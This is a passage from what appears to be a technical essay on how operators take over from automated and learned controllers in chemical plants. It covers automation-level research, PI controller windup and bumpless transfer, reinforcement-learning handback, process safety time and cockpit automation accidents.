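The meta-analysis is best known for its claim that people are much more vulnerable to automation failures once a machine takes over some or all of the choice of what to do. It divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a separate analysis of six experiments in which the automation went from helping with analysis to helping select the action, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the average for performance after a failure fell to −0.90.

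A display that calculates how much capacity the distillation column's condenser has lost would be on the safer side of this boundary, but software that recommends a new reflux flow would be past it, even if the operator still types in the number. Evonik's dashboard at Marl would therefore already carry some of the risk. The controller at Yokkaichi both selects and carries out its actions.

The claim fits the idea of passive processing well, because choosing an action forces a person to think about what it will do. But the figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, since the other four didn't measure performance after a failure. Onnasch and Manzey, who both helped write the meta-analysis, took part in both experiments. The other seven experiments that measured performance after a failure averaged only about −0.17. The boundary may well exist, and a plant designer can reasonably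 worry about it, but it is much less well established than the size of the −0.90 figure suggests.

In the rest of the data, the authors found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, so they doubted the advice that a medium level is always best. They wrote that people should keep some part in deciding and acting if takeover is a serious concern. They also found no effect of how clearly the displays showed what the automation was doing, although they had too few experiments to rule one out.

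### Licensed operators in a simulated control room

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Students can learn a laboratory task in a few hours, while an operator may have spent years with a process that has hundreds of interacting variables. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the trade-off in the other four experiments. One used military staff on a task outside their expertise. In another, commercial pilots did better in routine work with more automation. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a return to manual control, and it found no effect.

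As of 2014, the evidence for worse takeovers came entirely from students. The meta-analysis reported that expertise made no difference to the pattern, but it included only one relevant experiment on experts, so it could hardly have detected a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had better data for this question, from simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear control room. They analysed an experiment in which licensed crews followed realistic procedures to test the equipment that relieves excess pressure in the plant. Crews worked manually and at three higher degrees of automation, in which a computerised system carried out more of the procedure for them. During the tests, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

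More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failed valve or change their workload. Their situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

The operators, however, felt less in the loop as automation increased, according to crew ratings in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), which presents what appears to be the same experiment. This effect was statistically clear (p < 0.01), while the improvement in situation awareness was borderline (p = 0.05). The operators may have misjudged their own performance, as people often do. But if their ratings are set aside for that reason, automation improved only one of the three remaining measures and had no detectable effect on the other two.

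The 2018 presentation also covered three other simulator studies. In one from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators unfamiliar with it stood by to deal with failures. The researchers expected the operators to fall out of the loop. They searched the data for crews that had lost awareness or performed badly, and experts reviewed the 17 most suspicious cases. They did not find the expected decline. But every crew worked with high automation, so the study could not show whether they would have done better with less.

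Another experiment, run in 2002 at a French simulator, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how well people handled failures, their awareness or their workload. It is weak evidence about expert operators because most participants were engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The reported statistics also imply a very small sample, probably six people if each worked at every level of automation.

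The last study, from 1998, raised the more basic problem of how to measure a plant's level of automation. Three specialists had classified six realistic scenarios by level. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications by counting how often controllers, protections and automatic programs had acted, and for how long, but they could give a scenario almost any level depending on the formula. A process plant contains hundreds of automatic devices that switch on and off as conditions change, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one number.

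This is a fair objection to treating degree of automation as a measurable property of a whole plant, but a weaker objection to comparing different ways of doing one task. An experimenter can vary whether a person chooses the reflux flow without saying how automated the column is overall.

### What counts as a failure?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who wrote the meta-analysis, responded to the nuclear study in 2020. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation) gave five reasons why the study could not support such strong conclusions.

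Their main objection was that the automation never failed. The relief valve failed, but the procedure system kept working and may well have helped the crew respond. They wrote that a proper test would have made the procedure system suddenly unavailable, or had it suggest a wrong step or leave out a critical fact. A working system that gives more help could easily improve fault handling, so it would be no surprise to find no loss in performance.

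This is the strongest of the five. In their earlier comparison with the meta-analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning classed the lack of effect on performance, from what looks like the same experiment, as a result about routine work. In 2020 they presented it as failure performance and stated that they had no measure of routine performance. Whether the crews were doing routine work or coping with a failure depends on whether one considers the procedure system or the valve.

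Wickens and colleagues also objected to how the study measured situation awareness. The operators had judged which process variables were important at a given moment. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is the knowledge that would help in a takeover. Wickens and colleagues suspected that the questions partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure because its scores varied with the scenario, which knowledge of the plant alone would not explain. This gives the measure some support, but scores can vary with the scenario without showing whether operators know the current readings.

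Wickens and colleagues also faulted the study for using too few crews, lacking a comparison with routine work and giving too little weight to the operators' ratings. With eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference in failure performance. They accepted that whether their own theory applied to real work settings was an open question, and they called for more experiments of this kind.

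Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They contested each of the points and held to their sceptical conclusion.

The argument about what counts as an automation failure matters for chemical plants. When the condenser fouled, nothing in the control system broke. The pressure loop worked as designed until its valve reached the end of its range. A definition that counts only broken or mistaken automation would exclude this handoff, and so would one that counts only broken equipment, if a dirty condenser doesn't count as broken. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the subject in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), where they argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to test predictions about human performance. They challenge narrow definitions with three aviation safety events.

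They are right that automation can leave a person in trouble without breaking, but the nuclear experiment is still poor evidence about takeovers because its crews kept their help. On the column, the operator must continue alone once the controller can no longer handle the problem. The complete breakdowns in the student experiments are closer to what an operator at Yokkaichi faces after just switching off the AI, even though the students are a poor match for the operator.

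### Students, experts and training

Researchers might be able to study students instead of expert operators and correct for the difference. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reanalysed three studies from the US nuclear regulator's human performance programme to support the use of novices. One study had 71 students with an average age of 20, and another had 18 expert operators with an average age of 46. The paper compared workload in common control-room tasks. Even if students and experts respond to workload in similar ways, they may differ in how quickly they can make sense of an unfamiliar plant state, which a takeover requires.

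Chen and colleagues analysed 212 reports of operating events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2007 to 2021 and built a statistical model of 11 factors that affect situation awareness. In the model, poor training and stress were the main drivers of its loss. Event reports contain only what investigators chose to record, so they may understate the effect of something as gradual as long hours of passive monitoring. But if training matters as much as the model suggests, experiments on students with a few hours' practice could overstate the loss that a well-trained crew would suffer.

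An experiment could settle the dispute by having licensed or long-experienced operators supervise a controller for hours, removing the controller in the middle of a disturbance, and comparing their performance with that of operators who had been running the process themselves. It would need to test the operators' knowledge of the plant's state just before the controller was removed, and include enough crews to detect a moderate difference. Full-scale simulators and experienced crews are expensive, which probably explains why so much of the evidence still comes from students.

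## What happens when control passes back, and how much time is there?

When control passes back to an operator, software can keep the valves from jumping, but it cannot pass on the reasons for their positions. The operator may also have very little time to act. A good controller compensates for a growing fault, so nothing on the screen looks wrong until the controller has no capacity left. A fault can take six hours to develop and still leave the operator less than 17 minutes between the alarm and the trip.

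### How a good controller hides a fault

The contents of a hypothetical reactor give off heat as they react. Cooling water flows through a jacket around the reactor, and a controller holds the temperature at 80 °C by adjusting the cooling valve. All figures for this reactor are illustrative.

The controller is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the most common kind. It belongs to the PID family, which can also react to how fast the error is changing. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of regulatory controllers used PID. The PI law is

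u = K · (e + (1/Tᵢ) · ∫ e dt)

where u, K (the gain) and e (the error) are as in the formula for the distillation column, except that e counts degrees above the setpoint because a hotter reactor needs more cooling. Tᵢ, the integral time, sets how quickly accumulated error moves the valve.

The textbook chapter *PID Control* proves that the integral removes the error completely. Suppose the valve and the temperature are both steady, but the temperature is half a degree too high. The integral grows every minute, so the valve must keep opening. This contradicts the assumption that the valve was steady, so the process can settle only when the error is zero.

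A controller should hold the temperature steady, but when it does, operators can learn almost nothing about a slow fault from the temperature. If deposits foul the cooling jacket over six hours, the controller opens the coolant valve from 50% to 100% to keep the reactor at 80 °C. The reactor then has no cooling in reserve, although the temperature display has not changed.

Instruments can also fail to show a fault. In *Averting dangers of automated controls*, Lieberman recalls a daily round at a Texas City refinery in 1975, when he saw a local gauge reading 450 psi on a distillation column that normally ran at 290 and was designed for 360. A corrosion inhibitor had plugged the relief valve and the small opening through which the controller sensed the pressure. The high-pressure alarm used the same opening, so it could not give an independent warning. He switched the steam to manual, using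 the gauge as his guide, and moved the alarm to another point on the column.

Lieberman, who has worked in the industry for more than 50 years, switches to manual whenever an instrument or control loop contradicts other plant data. That makes sense when the measurement is wrong, because the controller is responding to a false reading. Switching to manual would not help with the fouled reactor, where the measurement is right and the valve is already where an operator would put it.

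### Windup and bumpless transfer

Now suppose someone raises the feed rate, which adds 250 kW of heat that the cooling cannot remove. It takes 25,000 kJ to warm the reactor and its contents by one degree, about as much as six tonnes of water would need. The temperature therefore rises at

250 kJ/s ÷ 25,000 kJ/K = 0.01 K/s = 0.6 K per minute

The valve cannot open any further, but a simple PI controller keeps adding up the error, which is called **integrator windup**. If the gain is 5% of valve opening per degree and the integral time is 20 minutes, the formula gives an opening of about 210% by the time the reactor reaches 94 °C.

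If the operator cuts the feed and the temperature falls back to 80 °C, the integral term alone is still above 140%, so the valve stays wide open and the reactor cools past its setpoint. The valve begins to close only after the reactor has been too cold for some time, and an operator could easily conclude that it had stuck. Control Guru, a teaching site, describes the same confusion at the other end of the range, where the output seems stuck at 0% while the software is computing negative valve positions.

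Engineers have known about windup for decades and can prevent it in several ways. One method compares the computed valve opening with the real one and uses the difference to pull the integral back. Another stops the integral from growing while the valve is at its limit. *PID Control* notes that windup can also occur when an upper controller provides the setpoint for a lower one and someone switches the lower one to manual. The upper controller keeps adding up an error it can no longer correct. An operator who takes over one part of a control scheme may therefore leave another part winding up.

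**Bumpless transfer** is the name for the matching of outputs when an operator returns a loop to automatic. The software sets the integral part of the output to

I = current valve opening − K·e

If the operator has left the valve at 70%, the reactor is 2 degrees too warm and the controller's gain is 5% per degree, the controller sets its integral term, I, to 70 − 5 × 2 = 60%. Its first output is then 60 + 10 = 70%, so the valve doesn't move. When control passes to the operator instead, the valve keeps its last position until the operator moves it.

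Some controllers calculate a change in valve position rather than the position itself, which makes it easy to switch between controller types. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrated this by switching a loop from manual to PI control, then to a more elaborate controller and back. The transfers were smooth even while the process was still changing. That loop responded in milliseconds, but the method does not depend on speed.

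Matching the outputs guarantees only that the valve doesn't jump at the moment of the switch. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) cites a known example in which each of two controllers could keep a process stable on its own, but switching between them made it unstable. An operator who keeps switching between automatic and manual to find something that works could conceivably make matters worse, even if every transfer is bumpless.

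### Taking over from a learned controller

Someone who takes over from a PI loop can work out why the valve is where it is from the error, its history and two constants. They can't do the same with a reinforcement-learning controller, because it may move several valves together and no single term in its rule accounts for the position of any one valve.

The best engineering account of switching such a controller on and off comes from building cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane on the chillers of a university and a commercial building. Every five minutes, the software took 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. It scored about 100,000 possible combinations with a group of neural networks, discarded those likely to break a constraint,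 and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It saved 9% and 13% of energy at the two sites, compared with Trane's rule-based control.

The software scored all 12 settings together, so the value it chose for one may depend on the other 11. An operator who corrects only the setting that looks odd could make the others unsuitable.

This controller also masked sensor faults by learning to compensate for sensors that were slightly out of calibration. That is useful while it is running, but a person who took over and trusted those sensors would inherit an error that the software had been correcting. A PI loop's compensation is visible in the valve position, whereas this controller's was spread through the weights of its neural networks.

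The third difficulty is how the controller behaves outside its training conditions. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of past data, all from a rule-based system that kept making many of the same choices. The networks often learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the weather and load alone, yet their predictions still looked accurate on the old data. An operator watching the plant could not have seen the problem. The team found it only by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as an engineer would expect.

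To make the AI safe to switch off, Luo and colleagues modified the building's control system so that it could return to its ordinary rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI hands control back to those rules when it has no safe action available. A handback does not necessarily mean the plant is in trouble. Luo and colleagues found that the facility managers' constraints sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action.

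The trials alternated between the two controllers each day. The researchers discarded the first two hours of data after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. They chose this margin rather than measuring it, but it suggests how long decisions made before a takeover may continue to affect a process. During that time, an operator sees the effects of their own actions mixed with those of the controller's earlier actions.

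Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe similar safeguards in Google's data centres. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the system moves smoothly to a neutral state if the AI breaks a safety constraint. This is the company's account of its own system and does not report how often either event has happened. The economics survey does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without better public evidence, although Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one Google used.

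In both cases, control returned to rules that had run the equipment before. The butadiene column at Yokkaichi has no such rules for its two valves, so the operator is the fallback.

Control theorists have studied how to choose when to switch controllers. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (2022) pairs a learned controller that may be unstable with a fallback known to be stable, and a supervisor program selects between them. The design is meant to limit the damage however bad the learned controller is, while losing little performance when it is good. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) switches to a stable PID controller when performance crosses a threshold, and proves that the process then settles.

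That proof assumes that the fallback can bring the process back from wherever it takes over. On the fouled reactor, no controller can do this with the cooling valve alone, because the valve is already fully open. A supervisor would have to monitor how much cooling is left, since performance is perfect until the cooling runs out and waiting for it to worsen would take too long.

Engineers can also test a learned controller before they connect it. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) searches for the combinations of sensor noise, delay and drift at which a controller starts to fail. It estimates the risk of failure and adds a margin based on how much such estimates underestimated the risk for other controllers. It approves the controller only if the total is at most 5%. Otherwise it rejects the controller or abstains, and a conventional controller runs the process.

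In simulations of a paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. The mathematical guarantee only limits the chance of approving an unsafe controller to 10%, and it doesn't cover disturbances outside the range of conditions that the engineers specified. The test also takes place before the controller starts work, so operators can't use it during an upset to check whether conditions have moved outside that range.

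A different approach is to make the learned rule readable. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) use reinforcement learning to adjust the numbers in a written operating recipe and its simple controllers. An operator who took over would find a recipe step and a setpoint rather than a neural network's output. On a simulated industrial polymerisation reactor, this performed nearly as well as an optimal controller. It looks like the more promising route for handoffs, though nobody has shown that operators take over better from it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that significant research is still needed before such methods can be guaranteed to stay within hard safety limits.

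### Seventeen minutes on the reactor

The reactor has an alarm at 85 °C and a trip at 95 °C. If the temperature rises by 0.6 °C a minute, it reaches the trip point 16.7 minutes after the alarm. Suppose the operator needs 2 minutes to detect the problem, 8 to diagnose it and 5 to act.

| Minutes after the feed increase | Temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 °C | The cooling valve is already fully open |
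| 8.3 | 85.0 °C | The alarm sounds |
| 10.3 | 86.2 °C | The operator detects the problem |
| 18.3 | 91.0 °C | The operator has a diagnosis |
| 23.3 | 94.0 °C | The operator has cut the feed |
| 25.0 | 95.0 °C | The reactor trips |

The operator finishes with less than two minutes to spare, which may not be enough because material already in the reactor can keep reacting after the feed stops.

If a learned controller had been running the reactor, the operator might need another 3 minutes to work out what it had done, such as whether it opened the cooling valve because of the fouling or as part of an adjustment that also involved the feed and the pressure. That would bring the total to 18 minutes, and the reactor would trip first. The safety system should then bring it to a safe stop, so the immediate result would be lost production and a restart rather than an explosion.

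The calculation assumes that the temperature rises steadily, but most reactions speed up as they get hotter. If each extra degree adds 25 kW of heat beyond the extra lost to the jacket, the time from alarm to trip falls to about 8.5 minutes, and the operator would still be diagnosing the problem when the trip occurs.

An alert when the valve passes 80% open would help far more than a faster operator. The valve opens from 50% to 100% in six hours, or 8.3 percentage points an hour, so the alert would come after 3.6 hours, 2.4 hours before the valve is fully open. In that time, the operator could ask for the jacket to be cleaned and refuse the feed increase.

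Such an alert is easy to set up but imprecise. The valve might open past 80% on every hot afternoon, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alert. On some valves the last part of the travel adds little flow, so the cooling may be nearly exhausted at 80%. A learned controller could also spread its compensation over several valves without any of them reaching 80%. An estimate of the remaining cooling capacity would be a better trigger, but the plant would have to build and maintain it.

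### Process safety time

The time available is formally called **process safety time**. EEMUA's glossary, following an international standard, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. EEMUA is an association of companies that use engineering equipment, and it publishes a widely used guide to alarms.

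Suppose the reactor becomes dangerous at 110 °C. If the temperature rises steadily, it reaches that point 50 minutes after the feed increase. The operator can use only the 16.7 minutes between the alarm and the trip, a third of the total. The last 25 minutes are left for the safety system to respond. A table in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) similarly separates the time before the trip setting is reached from the time left for the safety system.

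The process safety time depends on when the failure is taken to have begun. It is 50 minutes if counted from the feed increase, but nearly seven hours if counted from the fouling, which would make the reactor look very forgiving. The definition allows either starting point, though nobody would have received an alarm for just over six hours of the longer period. A member of the committee for the process industry's safety standard said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that people often use the term "process safety time" wrongly. The committee was drafting a new term, "maximum equipment response time", for the part of that time that safety equipment has to meet.

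Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, measure the available time from the alarm, which is more useful for judging an operator's chances of responding in time. As in Alhazmi's state summary, they divide the remaining margin by the rate of change, but they measure the margin from the alarm setting to the hazard. They then check the result with a simulation, because the rate seldom stays constant. They applied the method to three simulated failures at a xylene recovery column. In one, a blocked line at the top sent the pressure from its normal 0.6 bar past the alarm at 0.9 bar towards the design limit of 5.3 bar. In another, a condenser lost the refrigerant that chilled the gas on its way to a compressor, and the compressor overheated. In the third, the liquid at the bottom of the column drained away.

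In all three cases, the time available was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's alarm guide recommends as a minimum for responding to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that these alarms could not count as an effective layer of protection. For alarms that do count, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* recognises up to a tenfold cut in risk in the lower of its two classes. The reactor, with less than 17 minutes, would also fall short of EEMUA's minimum.

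### How quickly do operators respond?

White writes in *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* that a disproportionate share of process safety incidents involved actions that did not go as planned or came too late. Measurements of how long operators need to respond are much scarcer than guidance on how much time they should have.

The closest match to the reactor is an experiment that Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues describe in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. In it, 61 chemical engineering students watched a simulated distillation column and picked the cause of each fault from a list. They took an average of 144 seconds from the start of a fault to diagnose it. A display that predicted alarms about 28 seconds ahead cut this to 124 seconds but did not make the answers more accurate.

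If detection and diagnosis took 144 seconds on the reactor instead of ten minutes, the operator would finish in about ten and a half minutes, including the time to reconstruct the controller's actions. That would be before the trip if the temperature rose steadily, but not if the reaction sped up. The assumed times may therefore be pessimistic.

But the students had an easier job. They knew a fault was coming, had only one unit to watch and did not have to correct anything. Even so, without the predictions they averaged only 0.70 out of 1, and that scoring gave half marks for a wrong answer in the right part of the column. They also could not tell a fouled condenser from a loss of cooling water, because the simulated column had no measurement of cooling water flow. Adhitya and colleagues accepted either answer, but a real operator would have to choose, since one fault calls for cleaning and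 the other for restoring the water supply.

Professionals have been timed on the simpler task of handling alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports a simulator study in which refinery operators and pipeline controllers took 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived every ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds when 30 did. At the slower rate, 30 alarms take about 13 minutes to handle, so a queue formed. Professionals and students were about equally fast at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. Experience may therefore matter most in an upset, and the students' diagnosis times could overstate what an experienced operator needs, although handling an alarm is a much smaller job than finding the cause of a fault.

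The nuclear industry has tried to predict operators' response times with the human cognitive reliability (HCR) model. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) checked the model against timings from a full-scale simulator. The results supported the basic framework, but they depended heavily on how the analyst classified the operator's behaviour, and they raised doubts about the model's methods for estimating the typical response time. A chemical plant that relied on such a prediction would need to check it with its own operators.

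None of these studies timed people taking over from a learned controller. The 3 minutes allowed for reconstructing its actions is a guess, and the operator could need almost no time for this if they can safely cut the feed without knowing what the controller was doing.

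## How has automation surprised pilots?

Cockpit automation has often surprised pilots while working as designed. It did something the crew did not expect, or it left them with an aircraft whose condition they did not understand. Flight recorders log what the aircraft and its controls do second by second, so investigators can reconstruct in unusual detail what happened when pilots took over.

### Losing track of the mode

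An autopilot has many modes, and each mode determines what the autopilot is meant to hold, such as an altitude, a speed or a rate of descent. Sarter, Woods and Billings described automation surprises in the cockpit in 1997. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace these surprises to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it is doing. A pilot may be wrong about which mode is active, what that mode will do next, or why it changed.

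Early Airbus A320s offered an easy way to get the mode wrong. Pilots set the descent with a knob that controlled an angle in one mode and a vertical speed in another. A push-button switched between the two, and their displays looked alike. Suppose a pilot wants to descend at 3.3 degrees:

1. The autopilot is in vertical speed mode, but the pilot believes it is in angle mode.
2. The pilot turns the knob until the display shows −33, and reads this as −3.3 degrees. It means 3,300 feet per minute.
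3. At a ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would need only about 850 feet per minute. The aircraft goes down nearly four times as fast as the pilot intended.
4. No fault alarm sounds, because nothing has failed. The pilot has to notice the error from the descent itself.

In January 1992, an A320 descended unusually steeply and hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators suspected, but could not prove, that the pilots had entered a descent setting while the autopilot was in a different mode from the one they intended. Woods and Sarter call such a mistake a **mode error**. It happens when the same input has different effects in different modes and the user has lost track of which mode is active.

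A pilot can also know which mode the autopilot is in but misjudge what it will do. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes the captain of a Boeing 757 whose first officer set a target of 6,100 feet and selected flight level change mode. That mode did not enforce the altitude restrictions along the approach. A pilot who expected the autopilot to comply with them might not discover the mistake until the aircraft violated one.

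Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover an automation surprise when the aircraft passes the point where it should have started down, or flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off. They seldom notice it on the displays that show the mode, and may have little time to recover once they discover it. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without a new instruction, the crew doesn't fully understand the automation, and the displays give little warning of what it will do next. Training managers told the researchers that they taught pilots a set of basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job.

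Woods and Sarter drew on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. They explain persuasively how surprises arise but don't say how often, and they say most cases end harmlessly because crews correct them. Two decades later, Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still considered them a significant safety concern. He contrasts explanations based on one person's thinking with those based on how people and equipment make sense of a situation together. The first kind suggests retraining the pilot, and the second suggests changing the cockpit as well.

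### China Airlines 006

Woods and Sarter also describe a "bumpy transfer of control", in which automation silently compensates for a growing problem and the crew takes over late and unprepared. This happened slowly with the fouled condenser, but in less than four minutes on China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board.

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747-SP was at 41,000 feet, nearly ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the automation throttled the engines back and then forward again in turbulence, but the outer right engine did not recover. The stronger thrust on the left pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it countered by turning the control wheel left.

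| Pacific time | Control wheel | Bank | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Centred | Almost level | Three engines speed up and the fourth lags |
| 10:12:42 | About 7° left | About 2° left | The fourth engine flames out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | About 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right | The speed is down to 225 knots, from about 250 |
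| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

The captain was worried about the falling airspeed and disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft then rolled right over and fell more than 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. Both pilots thought, while in cloud, that their attitude indicators, which show pitch and bank, had failed. The captain regained control after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. Parts of the tail had broken off and two people were seriously hurt.

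For most of the time before the takeover, the instruments looked reassuring. The attitude indicator showed the wings level or banked slightly left, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The control wheel showed how much the autopilot was correcting, but the captain was not holding it and did not normally look at it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the coming loss of control. The board thought the captain would probably have noticed the growing force if he had been flying by hand.

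The NTSB listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, but gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments. In the last 50 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, the attitude indicator showed the roll, right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The procedure in his training manual was to correct an engine failure with the rudder, which he had not used. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days, and those crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued their flights.

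The NTSB also considered fatigue. It was after two in the morning in Taipei, four or five hours past the captain's usual bedtime, and he had slept for about two hours during the flight. The investigators decided that fatigue had not impaired him, partly because he was alert to the situation as it developed. That is a weak reason, because his attention had narrowed to a single instrument, which fatigue can cause.

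### Air France 447

The autopilot on China Airlines 006 stayed on too long. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected without warning, and the crew had to take over an aircraft that was still flying steadily.

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain went to rest at about 02:02 UTC, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Eight minutes later, the airspeed readings stopped agreeing, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French investigation agency BEA, describes what followed.

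| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust control. One copilot takes over and soon pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 02:10:36 | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again. |
| 02:10:51 | A stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot at the controls applies full thrust and keeps the nose up. |
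| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. Nobody survives. |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's flight controls normally prevent a stall, but they had switched to a backup set of rules without that protection after losing reliable airspeed readings.

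The crew first noticed the autopilot disconnecting, and they did not know why. A series of messages appeared on the screen, but none indicated that the speed readings differed. One gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the copilot to fear flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

The copilot may also have been misled by the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot how to steer. The bars vanished and came back several times. When they reappeared just before the continuous stall warning, they had changed from holding altitude to a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change. The BEA thinks the copilot probably tried to follow the bars and may have believed that they would keep the aircraft at its cruising level, which would be a case of mode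 confusion. The procedure for unreliable airspeed included switching off the flight director, but nobody had started that procedure.

Later the stall warning became misleading. The system rejected its measurements of the wing's angle when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid and the warning returned, so the correct action could look like a mistake.

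The BEA identified many causes besides automation. Neither copilot had trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The shock of the disconnection probably contributed to the first abrupt inputs, and the two copilots stopped coordinating. The captain had left no specific instructions for crossing the stormy region ahead, and he had designated the less experienced copilot as his relief.

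The aviation industry and its regulators had also missed a warning. Earlier crews had reported losing airspeed readings in similar conditions, and the BEA found that those crews had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either. Air France had begun to replace the probes and modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. The European regulator, EASA, had reviewed the problem and decided not to make replacement compulsory.

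The aircraft was still controllable when the copilots took over. Its engines and control surfaces responded normally, and the left-hand speed reading was wrong for only 29 seconds. Holding a suitable pitch and thrust would probably have kept it flying while they worked out what had failed. That would have been hard for a crew in their position, though recognizing how little they needed to do was harder than the flying itself.

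### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were flying by hand and had to counteract an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

A faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without learning what it was. The night before, another crew had faced the same problem on the same aircraft and, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had stopped it by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail surface.

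After the first crash, Boeing and the US regulator, the FAA, told airlines how to use the switches. The Ethiopian crew used them but could not move the tail surface by hand at that speed, and they turned the power back on. So knowing how to disconnect an automated function may not be enough if the operator cannot then take over its task.

### From the cockpit to the control room

Plant operators can make mode errors too. Suppose a display uses one box for both the temperature setpoint and the valve position. Typing 60 sets the target to 60 °C if the loop is in automatic, but opens the valve to 60% if it is in manual. Advanced control can also supply a loop's setpoint and overwrite the number an operator has just entered. In either case, the operator may discover the mistake from how the process behaves, as pilots do from how the aircraft behaves.

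The masking on China Airlines 006 applies even more directly to chemical plants. The aircraft stayed almost level while its control wheel moved towards its limit, much as the cooling valve did on the fouled reactor.

The Air France crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, while the operator of the fouled reactor had about 8 to 17 minutes between the alarm and the trip. Startle probably matters less when people have time to recover. A plant also usually has an automatic shutdown, which has no equivalent on an aircraft in cruise.

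Airlines fly many aircraft of the same type, so thousands of pilots can learn from one crew's surprise, and many can train on the same simulator. The crash of Air France 447 shows that pilots do not always learn the lesson in time. Chemical plants, however, are often one-offs. The controller at Yokkaichi was trained for one column, so operators elsewhere can learn only part of what they need from its mistakes.

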